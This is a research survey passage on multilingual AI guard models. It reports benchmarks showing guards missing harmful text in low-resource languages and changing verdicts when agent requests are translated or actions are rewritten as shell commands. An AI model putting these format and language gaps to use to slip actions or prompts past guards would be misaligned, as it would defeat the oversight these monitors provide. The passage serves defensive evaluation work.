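### Guard models and the languages they learn

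Most languages have few labelled attacks, so developers often translate English ones to train their guards. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes this process for 46 languages. Its developers wrote harmful English prompts, paired each with a similar harmless one, translated both and copied the labels. They did not translate the versions that wrap a request in a typical attack framing, because those framings are specific to English. This part of the training data therefore contains such framings only in English.

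Guards vary a lot in how well they transfer to other languages. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) compares several on prompts from PolyGuard, a largely translated benchmark. The table shows their F1 scores in percent.

| Guard | English | Spanish | Russian | Japanese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, 7 billion parameters | 88.8 | 83.1 | 81.0 | 72.2 | 52.8 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 76.8 | 70.9 | 69.3 | 64.0 | 64.1 |
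| Qwen3Guard, 4 billion, strict mode | 89.3 | 86.8 | 87.5 | 84.8 | 85.5 |
| YuFeng-XGuard, 0.6 billion | 88.8 | 85.9 | 86.2 | 83.5 | 84.7 |

WildGuard and YuFeng-XGuard score the same in English, but in Arabic WildGuard loses 36 points and YuFeng-XGuard only about 4. YuFeng-XGuard is less than a tenth of WildGuard's size, so a guard evidently doesn't have to be large to handle these languages. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, also found that every family of models scored highest in English, and it calls English-centric results "a deceptive ceiling for performance".

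An average over many languages can also hide a weak one. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), a guard for models' answers, has an average F1 of 83.1 over 17 languages, but it misses 22.2% of harmful answers in Hindi, compared with 4.6% in English. It raised 1,482 false alarms on about 24,200 harmless answers, an FPR of about 6%. If 1 answer in 1,000 were harmful, only about 1.5% of its alarms would be correct.

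The largest gaps appear on RabakBench, a Singaporean benchmark with local languages. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reports that WildGuard's F1 was 78.9 on Singlish, Singapore's English-based creole, and 2.3 on Tamil. The commercial filter AWS Bedrock Guardrails scored 66.5 on Singlish and 0.06 on Chinese. The Tamil and Chinese scores almost certainly mean that the filters flagged hardly any of the harmful text in those languages.

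Some guards receive their rules as text, and the language of that text can also affect their judgments. In *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, researchers working with the company Mozilla.ai had three guards judge answers to asylum seekers' questions against the same policy in English and Farsi. Glider's two scores for the same answer differed by at least two points on a five-point scale in 22 to 32 of 60 cases, depending on which model had written the answers. The researchers ran Glider only once, so some of the differences may be random. Another guard, FlowJudge, changed its scores in at most 2 of 60 cases, but the researchers caution that it may look consistent only because it is lenient with everything.

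Suitable training examples can matter more than a guard's size. *BrowseSafe++* includes a guard with 0.8 billion parameters, trained on pairs of web pages that differ only in whether they contain an injection. On HTML pages, it had an F1 of 98.3 and an FPR of 1.35%, compared with 91.6 and 14.3% for GPT-6 Astra, the best general model tested. The comparison favours the trained guard because its training and test pages come from the same collection.

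In 24.4% of the collection's page pairs, the injection and the page share no language, most often because the injection is in English and the page is not. English patterns may therefore catch more attacks on the non-English web than tests with translated attacks suggest.

### Changing only the language of a request

*Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) changed only the language of the user's request, whereas the comparisons so far change the language of the text the guard judges. Its benchmark, LinguaGuardBench, has 1,220 steps from AgentDojo, 352 unsafe and 868 safe. At each step, a guard reads the request and the agent's history and planned action, then allows or blocks the action.

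The researchers translated the 58 different requests into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic. They kept the tool outputs, planned actions and labels identical, so a different verdict can't come from a different action. It could still be random, or a reaction to a trivial change in the text. They therefore also ran a placebo, in which they added a space at the end of the request and collapsed double spaces, and subtracted the share of verdicts that changed:

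effect of translation = verdicts changed by translation − verdicts changed by placebo.

For the guard TS-Guard in Turkish, for example, this is 9.3% − 4.5% = 4.8 percentage points.

They tested 19 guards, some only in German, French and Turkish. The table shows some of these guards, with the largest change in either direction across the languages tested.

| Guard | FPR, English | Recall, English | Largest change in FPR | Largest change in recall |
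|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.2% | 97.7% | none | none |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7.2% | 98.8% | +0.5 points (Turkish) | −0.4 points (Turkish) |
| Nemotron 3.5, 30 billion | 33.8% | 97.7% | +5.0 (Amharic) | +1.7 (Amharic) |
| Nemotron Nano, 9 billion | 17.2% | 54.0% | −1.4 (Amharic) | −7.4 (Amharic) |
| TS-Guard, 7.6 billion | 7.1% | 89.2% | +3.6 (German) | −3.1 (Turkish) |
| ShieldAgent, 7 billion | 43.8% | 91.8% | −7.6 (German) | +2.3 (French) |

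The error rates of the frontier guards changed by at most about one point. Only guards with fewer than 10 billion parameters lost a statistically significant amount of recall, while several guards with 12 to 30 billion blocked more safe steps. ShieldAgent became more accurate in German because it blocked fewer safe steps, so a changed verdict can be an improvement. For some guards, translation is a smaller problem than the errors they already make in English. Nemotron Nano missed 46% of unsafe steps in English and lost another 7.4 points of recall in Amharic.

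Recall or FPR changed significantly in 39 of 77 combinations of guard and language. If translation had no effect, chance would produce about seven or eight such changes. But Demirkiran and Ernstberger think their confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because the 1,220 steps share only 58 requests.

A few of these requests account for much of the effect. One begins "Perform the following tasks in the order they are given" and continues with a numbered list. Gemma 4, a model with 26 billion parameters, blocked 97% of this request's 69 steps in Turkish and 62% in English. On a similar list, a small Nemotron model's rate rose from 0% in English to 62% in Swahili. On another, TS-Guard's rate fell from 92% to 33% in Swahili. These requests are also long, so the numbering may not be the cause. TS-Guard's rate also rose from 12% to 92% on a Turkish request for a hotel in Paris, which was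 not a numbered list.

The effect grew as languages became rarer in training data. After subtracting the placebo, translation changed an average of 1.5% of verdicts in French, 2.1% in German, 3.1% in Turkish, 4.2% in Swahili and 4.4% in Amharic across nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters. Swahili is about as scarce as Amharic but uses Latin letters, which suggests that scarcity matters even without a change of script. Amharic was the only language with a non-Latin script, so the test can't show how much script adds to the effect of scarce training data. No one on the team reads Swahili or Amharic, so translation errors may also have contributed to the changes in those languages.

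Rewording the requests in English had less effect. Across six rewritten versions, including one with typing errors, no general-purpose guard's rate of changed verdicts exceeded the placebo rate by more than 1.4 percentage points.

On the original steps, Gemini gave the same verdict with and without the user's request in all 3,660 comparisons. It evidently judged the steps from the agent's history and planned action, so changing the request's language didn't change any of its verdicts. The test also leaves the injected text in its original language, so it doesn't measure whether any guard can recognize an attack in Swahili.

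### Changing only the format of an action

*ToolRosetta*, by the same two researchers, tests the same 1,220 steps with the actions rewritten as Python code or shell commands. A program checked that every version converted back to the original. The table compares the flip rates (the share of verdicts that changed) with those from LinguaGuardBench, all in percentage points above placebo.

| Guard | Request in the worst language | Action as Python | Action as shell command |
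|---|---|---|---|
| Safiron | 3.9 | 9.7 | 43.1 |
| ShieldAgent | 10.5 | 14.4 | 22.5 |
| AgentDoG | 6.9 | 10.8 | 18.8 |
| TS-Guard | 4.8 | 5.1 | 15.6 |
| StepGuard | not tested | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Nemotron 3.5, 30 billion | 4.1 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

For the four specialized guards in the first rows, the shell format changed two to eleven times as many verdicts as the worst language did. Most of the new errors were the false alarms on shell commands described earlier. The shell format also raised TS-Guard's FPR by 37.8 points on a third benchmark, one its developers had trained it for. So specialized training doesn't guarantee that a guard's verdicts will hold across formats, even on familiar tasks.

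StepGuard hardly changed, although it is also a specialized guard and comes from the same group as TS-Guard. Its developers trained it on examples with the same context but different actions, which may have taught it to look at what an action does. The test included only five specialized guards, too few to tell whether this is the reason.

Guards' verdicts also depend on the explanation that an agent gives for its action. Deleting the explanation changed more verdicts than the placebo did, by 12.5 percentage points for AgentDoG and 3.4 for Claude Sonnet 5. Claude raised fewer false alarms without the explanations, because in these steps the explanations often repeated the injected instruction. Replacing the formal call with an English sentence had less effect, at most about 3 points in the guards that accept free text.

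As with Unicode normalization, the remedy is to convert the input to a standard form before the guard reads it. A 40-line parser can turn the Python or shell version back into the original call, which restores the original verdict. This works because the researchers' program generated the code in a fixed, reversible style. Agents often write scripts with loops, conditions and several calls, and no short parser can reduce all of these to a single call.

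### Translating before screening

With translation, an operator can maintain one well-tested English filter instead of one per language. *Sentra-Guard* (Hasan, Mehedi and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical pipeline, which translates each prompt into English and then scores the translation with three components. One compares it with known prompts, another is a trained classifier, and the third estimates whether the text implies harmful intent. A weighted sum of the scores determines the decision. The pipeline takes 47 milliseconds on average, compared with less than one for a regex check. Its developers treat the translation program as a trusted component, so a mistranslation affects all three scores.

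The best evidence that translation helps comes from *Translate, then Detect* (2025), by researchers at Meta and two universities. They used hand-labelled comments that people had written in 17 languages, so the test doesn't depend on translated English. For each language, they compared the best pairing of a translator and an English toxicity classifier with the best classifier that read the original text.

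Translation had a higher AUC than direct classification in 13 of 16 languages when the direct classifiers had not trained on data from the same source as the test. This comparison somewhat favours translation, because the researchers chose the best option for each approach after seeing the results, and translation had more options because several translators were paired with several classifiers. With the same fixed classifier on both sides, translation still scored higher in 12 of 16 languages. Where a direct classifier had trained on similar data in the language being tested, translation scored higher in only 3 of 7. An operator with labelled local data may therefore do better by training a classifier on it than by translating.

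The benefit of translation grew with translation quality and with the amount of web text in a language, so translation helps least in the languages with the fewest other tools. But translation is improving. In *M-GATE* (2026), which compares language models by release date, the average translation score for low-resource languages rose from 0.33 to 0.51. The best recent models reach about 0.74, compared with an average of 0.85 for high-resource languages.

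Translation can also fail because many language models refuse to translate toxic text, which leaves the classifier with nothing useful to read. The Meta researchers reduced a Llama model's refusals by fine-tuning it on translation data, but this sometimes lowered detection accuracy in low-resource languages. An operator who keeps a model that refuses could treat each refusal as a match, which would catch some toxic comments but also flag any harmless ones that the model declined to translate.

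A translated copy, like a normalized one, makes it hard to redact only the matching words. The translator may also correct look-alike letters, drop invisible characters or rewrite a role label, which removes the features that character and structure patterns are meant to match. Those patterns should therefore run on the original text, and only keyword matching should run on the translation.

Translation can't be expected to make a filter work better than it already does in English. Even if the Portuguese attacks on the programming tutor were translated perfectly, the pipeline's miss rate would probably be close to its English rate of 25.1%. Demirkiran and Ernstberger suggest translating requests for guards that block too many safe steps, but they have not tested this.

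### What a machine-translated test measures

Most of the results above come from translated English tests, which is typical of the field. Mustafa and Wu reviewed 37 benchmarks, 27 of them about safety, and found only eight that consist entirely of texts by native authors. Another 25 combine native, translated and synthetic texts. Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, reviewed 43 studies and warn that automatic translation often introduces changes in meaning, grammatical errors and culturally irrelevant content. Of those studies, 33 assessed only models' answers and three assessed only prompts, so little of this research applies directly to input filters.

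Translated tests have the important advantage of keeping the content the same. If a guard catches an attack in English but misses an accurate translation, the difference must be due to the language. When English and Hindi attacks are collected separately, the Hindi ones might be harder to detect for other reasons.

An inaccurate translation breaks this comparison, because a text can lose its hostile meaning and keep its "hostile" label. If this happens to a share e of the attacks, and the guard flags them at its ordinary false-positive rate F, then

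measured recall = (1 − e)R + eF,

where R is its true recall. Mustafa and Wu cite LinguaSafe, a benchmark whose developers reduced the error rate of their Bengali translations from 71% to 12% by having language models and people revise them. Suppose that every such error made an attack harmless, which is the worst case. A guard with a true recall of 90% and an FPR of 5% would then appear to have a recall of about 30% on the first version and 80% on the revised one. The guard would be the same in both tests.

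Translated tests can also make a filter look too good. A guard trained on text machine-translated from English may do well on a test of the same kind but worse on what people write in the target language. The problem is greater for pipelines that translate text into English before screening it, because if the test consists of machine-translated English attacks, the pipeline mostly turns them back into the original English. *Translate, then Detect* avoids this by using native-language comments, so its results are stronger evidence here than a higher score on translated prompts would be.

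Results on MultiJail, a set of 315 English prompts translated into nine languages, are hard to interpret. In the original study, models produced harmful answers about three times as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated the test with 13 models from 2025 and 2026 and found that the gap had largely closed for frontier models; for Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was 0.04%. Some models even fail more often in English, according to *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), which analysed 1.9 million responses in ten languages. One explanation it offers is that the prompts work best in the language they were written in. A small gap on MultiJail therefore means that a model handles translated English prompts consistently, but attacks originally written in other languages could still reveal a larger gap.

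Native text differs from translations in style as well as quality. In IndoSafety, an Indonesian benchmark that Mustafa and Wu discuss, models that seemed safe with formal Indonesian gave unsafe answers much more often when the prompts were colloquial or in a regional language. Of the 27 safety benchmarks in the review, 18 do not account for dialects or code-switching, the mixing of languages within a conversation or sentence. A filter can therefore pass all 18 without being tested on the mixed-language messages that many bilingual people write every day.

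False positives are even harder to judge from translated attacks. Only five of the 27 benchmarks measure them systematically. One of these, CSRT, tested filters that flag text a language model rates as statistically unusual. These filters would have had excellent scores on a test with only hostile texts, but they also blocked 87.1% of harmless Bengali questions and 97.9% of harmless questions that mixed languages.

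Collecting native data is slow and expensive. RTP-LX, which covers 28 languages, paid professionals $19 to $54 an hour to adapt its texts, and AfriHate, a collection in 15 African languages, required more than 20 institutions. Data written by native speakers can also be unrepresentative. About two thirds of the contributors to AraSafe, a set of 12,000 Arabic prompts, came from Egypt, so a filter that does well on it may fail on Moroccan or Iraqi Arabic.
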